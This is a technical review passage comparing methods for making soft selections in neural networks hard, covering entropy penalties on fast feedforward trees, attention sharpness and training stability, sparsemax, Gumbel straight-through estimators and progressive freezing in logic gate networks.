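A fast feedforward network replaces one wide layer with a binary tree whose leaves are small blocks of neurons. Each node computes a number p between 0 and 1 from the input. During training, the node outputs p times its right subtree's output plus (1 − p) times its left subtree's. After training, each node rounds p to 0 or 1, so each input follows one path to one leaf. A tree of depth 4 with 8 neurons per leaf has 128 leaf neurons, but each input passes through only 4 node neurons and 8 leaf neurons.

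The hardening loss is the sharpening loss applied to these two-way choices. For a batch B of inputs and a tree with nodes N,

L = L_task + σ Σ_{x ∈ B} Σ_N H(p_N(x))

where Belcak and Wattenhofer write h for σ. The sum over the batch makes σ hard to transfer. They used σ = 3 with batches of 256 in one experiment and 4,096 in another. If the code follows the formula as printed and averages the task loss over the batch, the penalty was 16 times stronger, relative to the task, for a tree of the same size in the second experiment. Averaging the penalty over inputs, while still summing over nodes, removes this dependence.

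The formula also penalizes indecision at every node for every input. In the depth-4 tree, an input passes through only 4 of the 15 nodes, so the penalty at the other 11 shifts their boundaries to suit inputs that never reach them. *DiPRL*'s path entropy avoids this by weighting each node by the probability of reaching it, and the same weighting would work here.

Belcak and Wattenhofer found that rounding a choice usually changes performance only slightly once its entropy is below 0.10. In nats, 0.10 corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2. But the errors compound with depth. On a path through seven such nodes, the chosen leaf has only 0.98⁷, or 87%, of the weight before rounding. The average over a batch can also be misleading, since it can be 0.10 when the choice is completely undecided for 14% of the inputs and completely hard for the rest.

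Scaling up the weights and bias of a single-neuron node hardens it without changing its decisions, as with the conditions in *DiPRL*. One could therefore harden a trained tree by scaling alone, but its leaves could not adapt to each input going entirely to one leaf.

All of the paper's results are for hard decisions. Belcak and Wattenhofer put these trees into a four-layer vision transformer and trained it on CIFAR-10.

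| Feedforward layers | Test accuracy | Speed-up of those layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 neurons | 84.7% | 1.00× |
| Tree, 32 neurons per leaf | 83.6% | 2.44× |
| Tree, 8 neurons per leaf | 82.8% | 3.29× |
| Tree, 1 neuron per leaf | 79.8% | 3.93× |

These figures show that hard routing can work with only modestly worse results, but not that the hardening loss was responsible. Each tree result is the best of three settings: σ = 5, σ = 10, and a tree whose boundaries were frozen from the start. The paper reports no run of this transformer without the loss, and its other experiments on small photographs used σ = 0 because the nodes hardened on their own.

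Unlike a leaf in a soft tree, a leaf behind a hard boundary also stops learning from inputs on the other side, and can overfit the few that remain. In a test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, deepening the tree from 1 to 5 levels raised accuracy on the training images from 85.8% to 96.0% but lowered test accuracy from 45.9% to 41.3%. Ordinary layers over the same range of widths improved from 49.3% to 53.0% on the test images. With 128 leaves and batches of 256, a leaf receives an average of only two examples per step. Belcak and Wattenhofer suggest using larger batches and occasionally swapping the weights p and 1 − p at a node, so that each side receives some of its neighbour's inputs.

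Entropy may not fall steadily even with the loss switched on. In a vision transformer with σ = 0.10, the second layer's entropy levelled off and the first layer's began to rise again. The authors took this to mean that the later layers needed better features from the earlier ones, and they suggest making the early layers wider. If a layer's entropy stalls, a larger layer is worth trying before a higher σ.

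A hardened tree divides the inputs into regions, each with its own small network, and the authors propose using this division to edit one region without disturbing the others. But every node tests a weighted sum of all the inputs, so for an image the path to a leaf is a list of sums over hundreds of pixels, which is much harder to read than the one-line program for balancing a pole.

### Attention when the number of items grows

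Attention is the most widely used soft selection. For each position in a text, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position it can read, and a softmax turns the resulting logits into weights. A wire in a logic circuit always selects from the same candidates, but the number of options for an attention head grows with the length of the input, so the head may have far more options in use than it had in training.

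Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must eventually spread out. Let δ be the spread of the logits, meaning the largest minus the smallest. The numerator of any softmax weight is at most exp(z_max/τ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(z_min/τ), so every weight is at most

exp(δ/τ) / n

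If δ stays bounded while n grows, every weight goes to zero. This happens in a transformer with a finite vocabulary because the inputs come from a finite set of vectors, the feedforward layers are continuous, and attention only takes weighted averages, so queries and keys stay within a fixed region however long the text is.

The bound matters at realistic lengths. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across its heads, with a maximum of 14.78. For a given spread, attention is sharpest when one token has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, which gives the top token a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−δ)) at τ = 1. That weight is about 7% at the average spread and over 99% at the maximum, so a few heads can still be sharp at this length.

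In their main experiment, they trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. Without retraining the model, they also tried an adaptive temperature, which lowers τ when the entropy is high. The second column of the table comes from a separate calculation of the highest possible weight for a head with a spread of 7.3, which is enough to put 0.99 on one of 16 items.

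| Items | Highest weight at a spread of 7.3 | Measured accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 0.92 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.59 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.27 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

A sharpening loss on attention would not ensure that it stays sharp on longer inputs. The logit spread needed to put 0.99 of the weight on one item is log(99(n − 1)), which is 7.3 for 16 items and 14.3 for 16,384. A penalty applied at 16 items has almost no gradient once the weight reaches 0.99, so training stops increasing the spread at about half of that required for 16,384. One can compute the spread required for the longest expected input and compare it with the head's actual spread.

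Picking the largest logit (setting the temperature to zero) is the equivalent of conversion, and it restores sharpness at any length. But Veličković and colleagues warn that it can lower accuracy, because on longer inputs the largest logit may belong to the wrong item. Their adaptive temperature only sharpens the blend, and its gains were statistically reliable but small. They call it an ad hoc fix and say the theorem still applies to it. They also could not add it directly to a trained Gemma model for algorithmic tasks written as text, because numbers in the text often span several tokens and a head should not focus on just one. Fine-tuning with the adaptive temperature did improve results on nearly all of 30 algorithms.

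Attention can be nearly uniform on short inputs too. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) describes samples whose items are so alike that every weight is close to 1/n, and lowers the temperature for those samples. Attention can also concentrate on the wrong token. According to *SSA* (2025), an unusually large value in the input can draw all the attention to one token, even if it is irrelevant. An entropy penalty would not discourage this, because the entropy is already low.

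### Low attention entropy and unstable training

Large spreads can make training unstable. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the average attention entropy of transformers for images, speech and text. Sharp drops in entropy coincided with jumps in the loss. In the worst cases, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

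To test whether low attention entropy destabilizes training, one experiment suddenly cut the attention temperature of a vision transformer from 1 to 0.1. A cut at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, drove the entropy to nearly zero and made training unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than a run without the cut.

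This is some evidence that forcing attention to be sharp early is dangerous, though it does not isolate entropy as the cause. Dividing the temperature by ten also multiplies two other things by ten in a single step: every logit, and the factor that scales gradients as they pass back through the softmax. A sharpening loss that rises slowly is a much gentler change, and Zhai and colleagues did not test one.

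Zhai and colleagues' remedy limits how fast the weights can grow. They prove that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls exponentially with the spectral norm of its query and key weights, which measures how much those weights can stretch a vector. They therefore divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiply it by a single learned number. They trained an image classifier with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Seven diverged with the standard method, while all eight converged with the new one, at an average accuracy of 81.4%. They applied the change to all linear layers, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with attention entropy.

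More recent theory suggests that the spread of the logits matters more than sharpness itself. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) bounds how much a softmax's output can change when its logits change, and the bound grows exponentially with the spread among the tokens a head attends to. If an input-dependent mask keeps only a few tokens with similar logits, the bound can be much smaller than for full attention, so this kind of sparse attention could be more stable. An entropy penalty sharpens by pushing logits apart, which raises the bound.

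This is another reason to start the penalty late when the selection is attention. Logging the entropy and spread of each head alongside the gradient size helps practitioners lower σ before the loss starts to oscillate.

### Whether sparse attention explains a prediction

Even if a head puts all its weight on one word, that word may not have decided the answer. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this link on three text classification tasks, two on the sentiment of reviews and one on news topics. The researchers replaced the softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero, rather than using an entropy penalty. One of these functions has an adjustable degree of sparsity.

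They compared the attention weights with two measures of how much each input word affects the prediction. One uses the gradient, and the other is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and these measures fell as attention became sparser.

The attention in these models acts on internal vectors, not on words. By the time a head reads the vector at the position of "good", earlier layers have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. To measure this mixing, Meister and colleagues computed the entropy of the words' influence on each vector, scaled so that 1 means every word has equal influence. The scaled entropy ranged from 0.46 to 0.93 across models and tasks, with or without sparse attention. They suspect that sparsity may even encourage the mixing, since a model that can read only a few vectors may benefit from having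 more information in each.

The result has limits. Neither measure of influence is a ground truth, and Meister and colleagues cite another study in which sparse attention did help explain decisions. They also tested only whether the weights of one attention layer point to the words that matter.

Making attention sparse in every layer can also show how information moves through the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained two small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. In the examples shown, both gave the right sums. The ordinary model's attention was spread widely. The sparse model attended first to the two digits to be added and then, in the next layer, to the carry if there was one. Because each step reads from few places, a person can follow the path through the layers. This is a toy task, and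 the paper's evidence is a set of attention patterns, not a test with readers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes similar training on larger models. These methods penalize the number of active attention links (an L0 penalty) instead of entropy, and one of them requires the sparse model to match the dense model's loss. An L0 penalty suits attention better than entropy does when a head needs several tokens, for example when a number is split across them. Two equal links incur twice the penalty of one, but the penalty doesn't force a choice between them unless the task can be done with only one.

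Whichever penalty made the attention sparse, one can test whether the attention pattern explains the model's predictions by deleting the words that the head attends to, then separately deleting an equal number of other words. If the predictions change about as often in both cases, the attention pattern does not explain them.

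## Choosing between the penalty and other ways to get hard choices

A sharpening loss changes what training minimizes. The main alternatives instead change how the network computes its selections: lowering the softmax temperature, making hard choices during training, replacing the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, or freezing the choices a few at a time. Most direct comparisons of these methods come from logic gate networks that classify small images.

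### Lowering the softmax temperature

Lowering the temperature τ from 1 multiplies the gap between any two options' scaled logits by 1/τ, but leaves the original logits and their order unchanged. Temperature annealing starts at a moderate τ, often 1, and lowers it during training, as Mommen and colleagues did. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) also allows the temperature of the gate choice to change during training.

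The penalty, by contrast, changes the logits, and the task loss can outweigh it. In the earlier two-option example, where the task loss is lowest at a weight of 0.6, a penalty with σ = 0.1 raises the weight only to about 0.67, because the task loss increases as the weight moves away from 0.6. Cutting τ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the 0.41 difference between the logits by ten, which raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.98 regardless of the task loss.

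But further training can undo the cut in τ. Logits a tenth as large give the same weights at τ = 0.1 as the old logits gave at τ = 1, so the blend with the lowest task loss is still available. A direct calculation with k = 1 shows that, after a cut to τ = 0.1, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 returns the selection to 0.6 in about a dozen steps. After a cut to τ = 0.02, the selection stays hard because the weight left on the other option is about two billionths and the gradient is practically zero. If τ falls slowly instead, the logits shrink with it. Once τ is below about 0.08, each step overshoots the blend, and the selection can end up on either option.

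Annealing therefore works by cutting off the gradient, which is also its cost. Kim gives the gradient on logit j as

(δ/τ) · s_j · (g_j − h)

where g_j is the output of option j, h is the output of the blend, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. For two options with outputs 1 and 0 and a lead of 0.5, the gradient on the leader is 0.235δ at τ = 1, 0.066δ at τ = 0.1 and 0.0009δ at τ = 0.05. At the lowest temperature the task loss can hardly correct a wrong leader, so lowering τ too early causes premature commitment, just as a strong early penalty does.

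Annealing suits a network whose option rankings have settled and whose selections must all end up hard. It needs no extra loss term, but it applies the same schedule to every selection, even though they may settle at different times. Under a penalty, by contrast, selections that have little effect on the task tend to harden first.

### Making hard choices during training

With a straight-through gradient, the network makes hard choices from the first training step. In the forward pass, each unit uses only its winning option, as it will after conversion. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the unit had output the soft blend. This is not the true gradient of the network that ran, but it carries some information about the losing options.

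Adding Gumbel noise lets other options win sometimes. For each option, the unit draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u), and adds g to the logit. It then uses the option with the largest sum. Each option wins with probability equal to its softmax weight at τ = 1.

With logits (2, 1, 0) and draws 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, so the sums are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The second sum is the largest, so the forward pass uses only the second option, which is chosen 24% of the time with these logits. The backward pass uses the softmax of the three sums, which is (0.31, 0.62, 0.07) at temperature τ = 1. The temperature affects only the backward pass, because dividing all the sums by τ does not change which is largest.

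Hard choices stop later layers from relying on blends. In a relaxed network, the earlier neuron with weights of 0.5 on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.2 on XOR outputs 0.5 for the inputs 0 and 1. With sampling, it outputs 0 or 1, each half the time, so later layers never receive the 0.5 that conversion would remove.

Without noise, the network in training and the extracted model select the same options, so the selection gap is zero. With noise, the probability that they agree on a selection equals that selection's largest weight. In both cases, converting grey-level inputs to bits still causes a computation gap.

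A choice can remain unsettled even when the gap is zero. This can happen in the earlier example of a unit that should output the average of two random bits. Picking either bit gives a mean squared error of 1/8, so blending no longer has an advantage. But direct calculation shows that the straight-through gradient lowers the logit of whichever bit the unit has just picked. Without noise, the unit keeps switching between the two bits, and with noise it drifts toward picking each with equal probability. A strong enough sharpening loss could settle such a choice, so the two methods can work together.

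Gumbel noise has also been used to train readable networks. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that its parts read and write separate variables. They trained the choice of variables with Gumbel noise and a falling temperature, then kept the options with the largest weights, which let them print the network as Python code. The 2026 follow-up *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* shows that a readable program can still be incorrect. Only one of its runs kept full accuracy through gradual hardening.

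### The results of *Mind the Gap*

Yousefi and colleagues tested Gumbel noise with straight-through gradients on CIFAR-10. Their main network had 12 layers of 256,000 neurons each and fixed random wires. Its discretization gap was 98% smaller than an ordinary network's, trained with soft blends. It also needed 4.75 times fewer steps to match the ordinary network's best accuracy after conversion. Each step took about 5% longer, so it reached that accuracy 4.5 times faster. The ordinary network was still improving when its 48 hours ran out, so this speedup holds only for the accuracy it had reached by then.

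With noise, the gap also stayed small as the networks grew from 6 to 12 layers. Ordinary networks had a smaller gap on easier data. With six layers, they lost between 0.14 and 0.38 percentage points of test accuracy on six datasets of handwritten characters or clothing, and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

Noise also cut the share of unused gates, those still near their initial entropy of about 2.27 nats, from 49.81% to 0.00%. The label "unused" can mislead, though, because the noisy network's last layer consisted mainly of gates that always output 1. These gates have low entropy and so count as used, but each only adds a constant to a class score.

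#### The smoothing argument

Yousefi and colleagues explain the smaller gap by the way noise smooths the loss. If L is the loss as a function of the softmax weights, its average over the noise is approximately

J(z) ≈ L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π²/12τ²) · tr(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled logits z/τ, and its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along each logit. The formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion. The noise has the same average for every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change a softmax, so the first-order term disappears. The second-order term is half of tr(H) times the variance of the noise, π²/6.

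Training with noise therefore penalizes curvature and favours solutions where small changes to the logits barely affect the loss. Converting soft selections to hard ones also changes the selections, so a flatter solution should lose less accuracy. The coefficient of the curvature term is 0.21 at τ = 2, 0.82 at τ = 1 and 82 at τ = 0.1, which suggests much stronger smoothing at low temperatures.

But a Taylor expansion is accurate only for small changes, and the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 at τ = 1 and 13 at τ = 0.1, so the formula is least accurate at low temperatures, where it predicts the strongest effect. Yousefi and colleagues also estimated the curvature of trained networks and found a smaller trace at lower temperatures, as the argument predicts. However, the traces were negative, which cannot happen at a true minimum. They attribute this to the randomness of gradient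 descent.

#### Temperature and the straight-through step

The next table gives their results for the 12-layer network at nine temperatures. The last column is the number of training steps until accuracy came within 1% of its maximum.

| τ | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Steps (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.7% | 54.6% | 972 |
| 0.05 | 56.6% | 56.4% | 602 |
| 0.10 | 57.4% | 57.0% | 632 |
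| 0.15 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 518 |
| 0.20 | 56.6% | 56.3% | 472 |
| 0.25 | 57.3% | 56.8% | 440 |
| 0.50 | 57.3% | 57.2% | 530 |
| 1.00 | 57.8% | 57.5% | 918 |
| 2.00 | 49.0% | 48.0% | 1,342 |

A temperature of 0.25 halved the training time compared with τ = 1 and lowered the best accuracy by 0.5 points. Temperatures from 0.05 to 1 all worked about equally well in the end. The poor result at τ = 2 may be partly due to a lack of training time, because 48 hours allow about 1.3 million steps at the speed Yousefi and colleagues report. The discretization gap was low at every temperature, so in this experiment τ affected training speed and accuracy more than the gap.

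To separate the effect of the noise from that of hard choices, Yousefi and colleagues also trained a network that added the noise but kept soft blends in the forward pass. It learned slightly faster than the straight-through version at the same temperature, but its discretization gap was larger, so hard choices in the forward pass removed some of the gap that remained with noise alone.

These comparisons are all with an ordinary softmax network or between versions of the noisy one. Yousefi and colleagues did not train a network with an entropy penalty, so we can't conclude from the 98% or the 49.81% that noise works better than a sharpening loss. A penalty would act directly on the high-entropy gates, but it might harden them on useless options. A fair test would train the same 12-layer network both ways, tune σ and τ with equal effort, and compare accuracy after conversion.

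### Whether the noise or the hard choices close the gap

Kim disputes the smoothing explanation. The formula averages over soft blends, but a network with straight-through gradients uses one gate at a time. The formula also treats the loss as a direct function of one softmax, although a gate in a deep network affects the loss only through many later layers.

Kim tested this by training logic gate networks with soft or hard choices, each with and without Gumbel noise, at five temperatures from 0.05 to 2. Two further methods adapt the temperature during training. All inputs were bits, so the gaps below come only from the selections. The accuracies are the lowest and highest across the five temperatures for six-layer networks, each averaged over three runs.

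| Choices in training | Noise | Peak gap, digits, τ = 2 | Final gap, digits, τ = 2 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | None | 24% | 0.6% | 50.7–58.2% |
| Soft | Gumbel | 40% | 2.1% | 52.6–58.0% |
| Hard | None | 0% | 0% | 50.9–58.1% |
| Hard | Gumbel | 1.1% | 0.0% | 18.9–58.4% |
| Hard, adaptive τ | None | 0% | 0% | 57.6–58.1% |
| Hard, adaptive τ | Gumbel | 2.2% | 0.0% | 58.0–58.6% |

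Adding noise made the gap larger with soft choices, but the gap was nearly zero with hard choices under the same noise. This is good evidence that the hard forward pass closes the gap, at least in networks of this size. The soft networks also mostly recovered by the end of training, and at τ = 1 or below, the final gap on the digits was 0.0% without noise.

The best accuracies are nearly the same for all six methods, between 58.0% and 58.6%. The methods differ in how much accuracy they lose at a bad temperature. Someone who can try several temperatures may therefore get just as good a circuit from an ordinary softmax network of this depth.

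Training with hard choices also does not guarantee low entropy. On the digits at τ = 1, training with hard choices and no noise left 84% to 93% of the neurons in each layer with more than 0.9 of their weight on one gate. The range was 75% to 96% for ordinary soft choices and 45% to 66% for soft choices with noise. Anyone who wants to use entropy to find doubtful choices may still need a penalty, even where conversion changes nothing.

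#### Adapting the temperature

Kim's adaptive method, called CAGE, keeps the backward temperature high while the choices are undecided and lowers it as they settle:

τ = 3 − 2.5 · (c − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

Here c is a moving average of the largest weight across all selections, and n is the number of options. With 16 gates, τ starts near 3 and is about 0.77 at c = 0.9. The forward pass makes hard choices throughout, so changing τ does not bring the gap back.

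This schedule protected the network from a failure at low temperatures. With hard choices, Gumbel noise and a fixed τ of 0.05, accuracy after conversion fell to about 50% on the digits. Kim attributes this to a self-reinforcing loop in which the gradient favours whichever gate the noise selected. Kim's gradient formula also suggests a simpler problem. At low τ the gradient is close to zero unless two noisy logits nearly tie, and then it is very large, so the network learns little from most steps.

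Yousefi and colleagues saw no such collapse, and their network still reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.05. The two settings differ in several ways, notably in training time. Their network took about 602,000 steps to reach that score, while Kim stopped at 60,000, so some of Kim's failed runs may have been learning slowly.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) proposes a related fix with two fixed temperatures, a low one for the forward pass and a high one for the backward pass. Of the methods compared on CIFAR-10, this one used the 16 gate types most evenly. Even use suggests that training explored the options, but it does not by itself make a circuit more accurate or easier to read.

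CAGE did less well in a later comparison on convolutional logic networks, which shows that removing the selection gap does not always produce the best circuit. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* reports that, with continued replacement of candidates, CAGE reached 63.3% on Compact-S, below both ordinary training followed by conversion and fixing all neurons at once during training. On Compact-M and TreeLogicNet-S, CAGE beat ordinary training by 0.6 and 0.7 points but again trailed fixing all neurons at once.

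### Replacing the softmax with a sparse function

Unlike a softmax, sparsemax can output exact zeros. It subtracts the same number t from every logit, sets negative results to zero, and chooses t so that the weights sum to 1. Of all nonnegative weight vectors that sum to 1, this one is closest to the logits in Euclidean distance. Entmax is a family of functions, indexed by a parameter α, that includes softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2).

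*Evidential Softmax for Sparse Multimodal Distributions in Deep Generative Models* (Chen, Itkina and colleagues, 2021) compares softmax with sparsemax on the logits (0.4, 1.4, −0.8). The table adds entmax at α = 1.5, calculated directly.

| Function | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 1 | 0 |

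For sparsemax, t is 0.4, so the second option gets exactly 1 and the others get 0. Conversion would not change this selection. Sparsemax is one-hot whenever the leader is at least 1 ahead of every other option. With two options and a lead of exactly 1, softmax gives the leader only 0.73.

Sparsemax does not force a hard choice, however. Halving the logits in the example gives weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and training can keep this blend if it lowers the task loss. The exact zeros also make mistakes hard to correct, because an option with zero weight receives no gradient and can return only if the logits of the options with nonzero weight fall. Once a selection is one-hot, no gradient passes through it to any logit, so an early mistake usually becomes permanent.

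A sharpening loss can be added to a sparsemax selection. For two options, direct calculation gives a push on the leading option of (σ/2) · log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 this is 2.3σ, about 50 times the push under a softmax. The push does not fade as p approaches 1, so the selection becomes exactly one-hot after a finite number of steps. Starting the sharpening loss late matters even more with sparsemax, because the task loss cannot reverse a one-hot selection.

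Chen, Itkina and colleagues criticize sparsemax for discarding reasonable alternatives. Their function keeps every option whose logit is at least average, which gives (0.27, 0.73, 0) in the example. This function suits a model that should preserve several plausible answers, but not a circuit that can use only one wire. They also warn that the usual log-likelihood loss is undefined when the correct answer has zero weight. This problem affects selections inside a network only if the task loss takes their logarithm.

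Sparse functions are most useful when a selection has many candidates and a few of them may keep nonzero weight. They remove some candidates before the selection is converted to a hard choice. A penalty, or a final step that picks the largest weight, can then be used to choose among those that remain.

### Freezing choices progressively

Freezing makes some selections hard while the rest of the network keeps training. Wang and colleagues do this layer by layer in compact Boolean networks. They freeze a layer once its average entropy has stayed close to that entropy's moving average for a set number of checks.

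They froze only the convolutional layers, which settled earlier than the others. In a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, the discretization gap shrank as they froze more layers during training. Freezing all the layers did not give the best final accuracy, probably because too little of the network could still learn. With four layers frozen, training ran 1.8 times faster than in the fully relaxed network, because hard gates take less computation and need no gradient for their choices.

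Wang and colleagues also found that freezing gave higher test accuracy than Gumbel noise at every noise setting they tried. They suggest that a frozen layer exposes the rest of the network directly to the errors that conversion makes, which random noise does not resemble. A well-tuned fixed schedule could match the entropy rule, whose main advantage is that it needs no separate schedule. Similarly, Gerlach found that fixing all neurons at the same time worked about as well as choosing a time for each.

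The rule can freeze a selection whose entropy is stable but still high. For example, a two-option selection that settles at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has a constant entropy of 0.67 nats. Checking the largest weights before freezing and measuring accuracy immediately afterwards is safer. A sharpening loss could lower the entropy first, but the entropy keeps changing while σ is rising, which may delay freezing. σ should therefore stay constant for a while before the entropy checks begin.

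The penalty can also conflict with another part of Wang and colleagues' method. Once a neuron has at least 0.95 of its weight on one combination of gate and wires, they reset that weight to 0.9 and replace the 15 other combinations with random new ones. This lets the neuron find better combinations, and it raised accuracy from about 53% to 56% in a small network. But the reset also raises the neuron's entropy to 0.60 nats, which a strong penalty would immediately push down again. The search for new combinations should therefore end before the penalty starts.

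### Matching the method to the need

The penalty is the easiest method to add to existing code and the only one here that explicitly trades hardness against task loss. It is a reasonable first choice when the network should stay soft where a blend matters a lot and become readable elsewhere. When the conversion itself ruins accuracy, the experiments above favour hard choices in the forward pass or freezing, because both let the network adapt to hard choices before training ends.

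One can also combine the methods in sequence by training with soft choices until the task loss flattens, then turning on a sharpening loss, and freezing each layer once its largest weights are close to 1. This order follows from how the methods work, but none of the comparisons above tested it.

| Need | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Harden selections only where the task permits | Entropy penalty | Useful blends can survive, and σ needs tuning |
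| Force every selection to harden at the end | Temperature annealing | The gradient vanishes, so mistakes stay |
| Train a deep logic network with almost no gap | Straight-through gradients, with Gumbel noise for exploration | The gradient is approximate, and a bad τ can ruin training |
| Avoid searching for a good τ with hard choices | CAGE | Freezing was more accurate in a later comparison |
| Remove most candidates from a long list | Sparsemax or entmax | Excluded options receive no gradient |
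| Let later layers adapt to converted ones and save computation | Progressive freezing | Frozen choices cannot recover |
| Use entropy to find doubtful choices before reading a circuit | Entropy penalty, alone or with straight-through gradients | Low entropy does not show that a choice is right |
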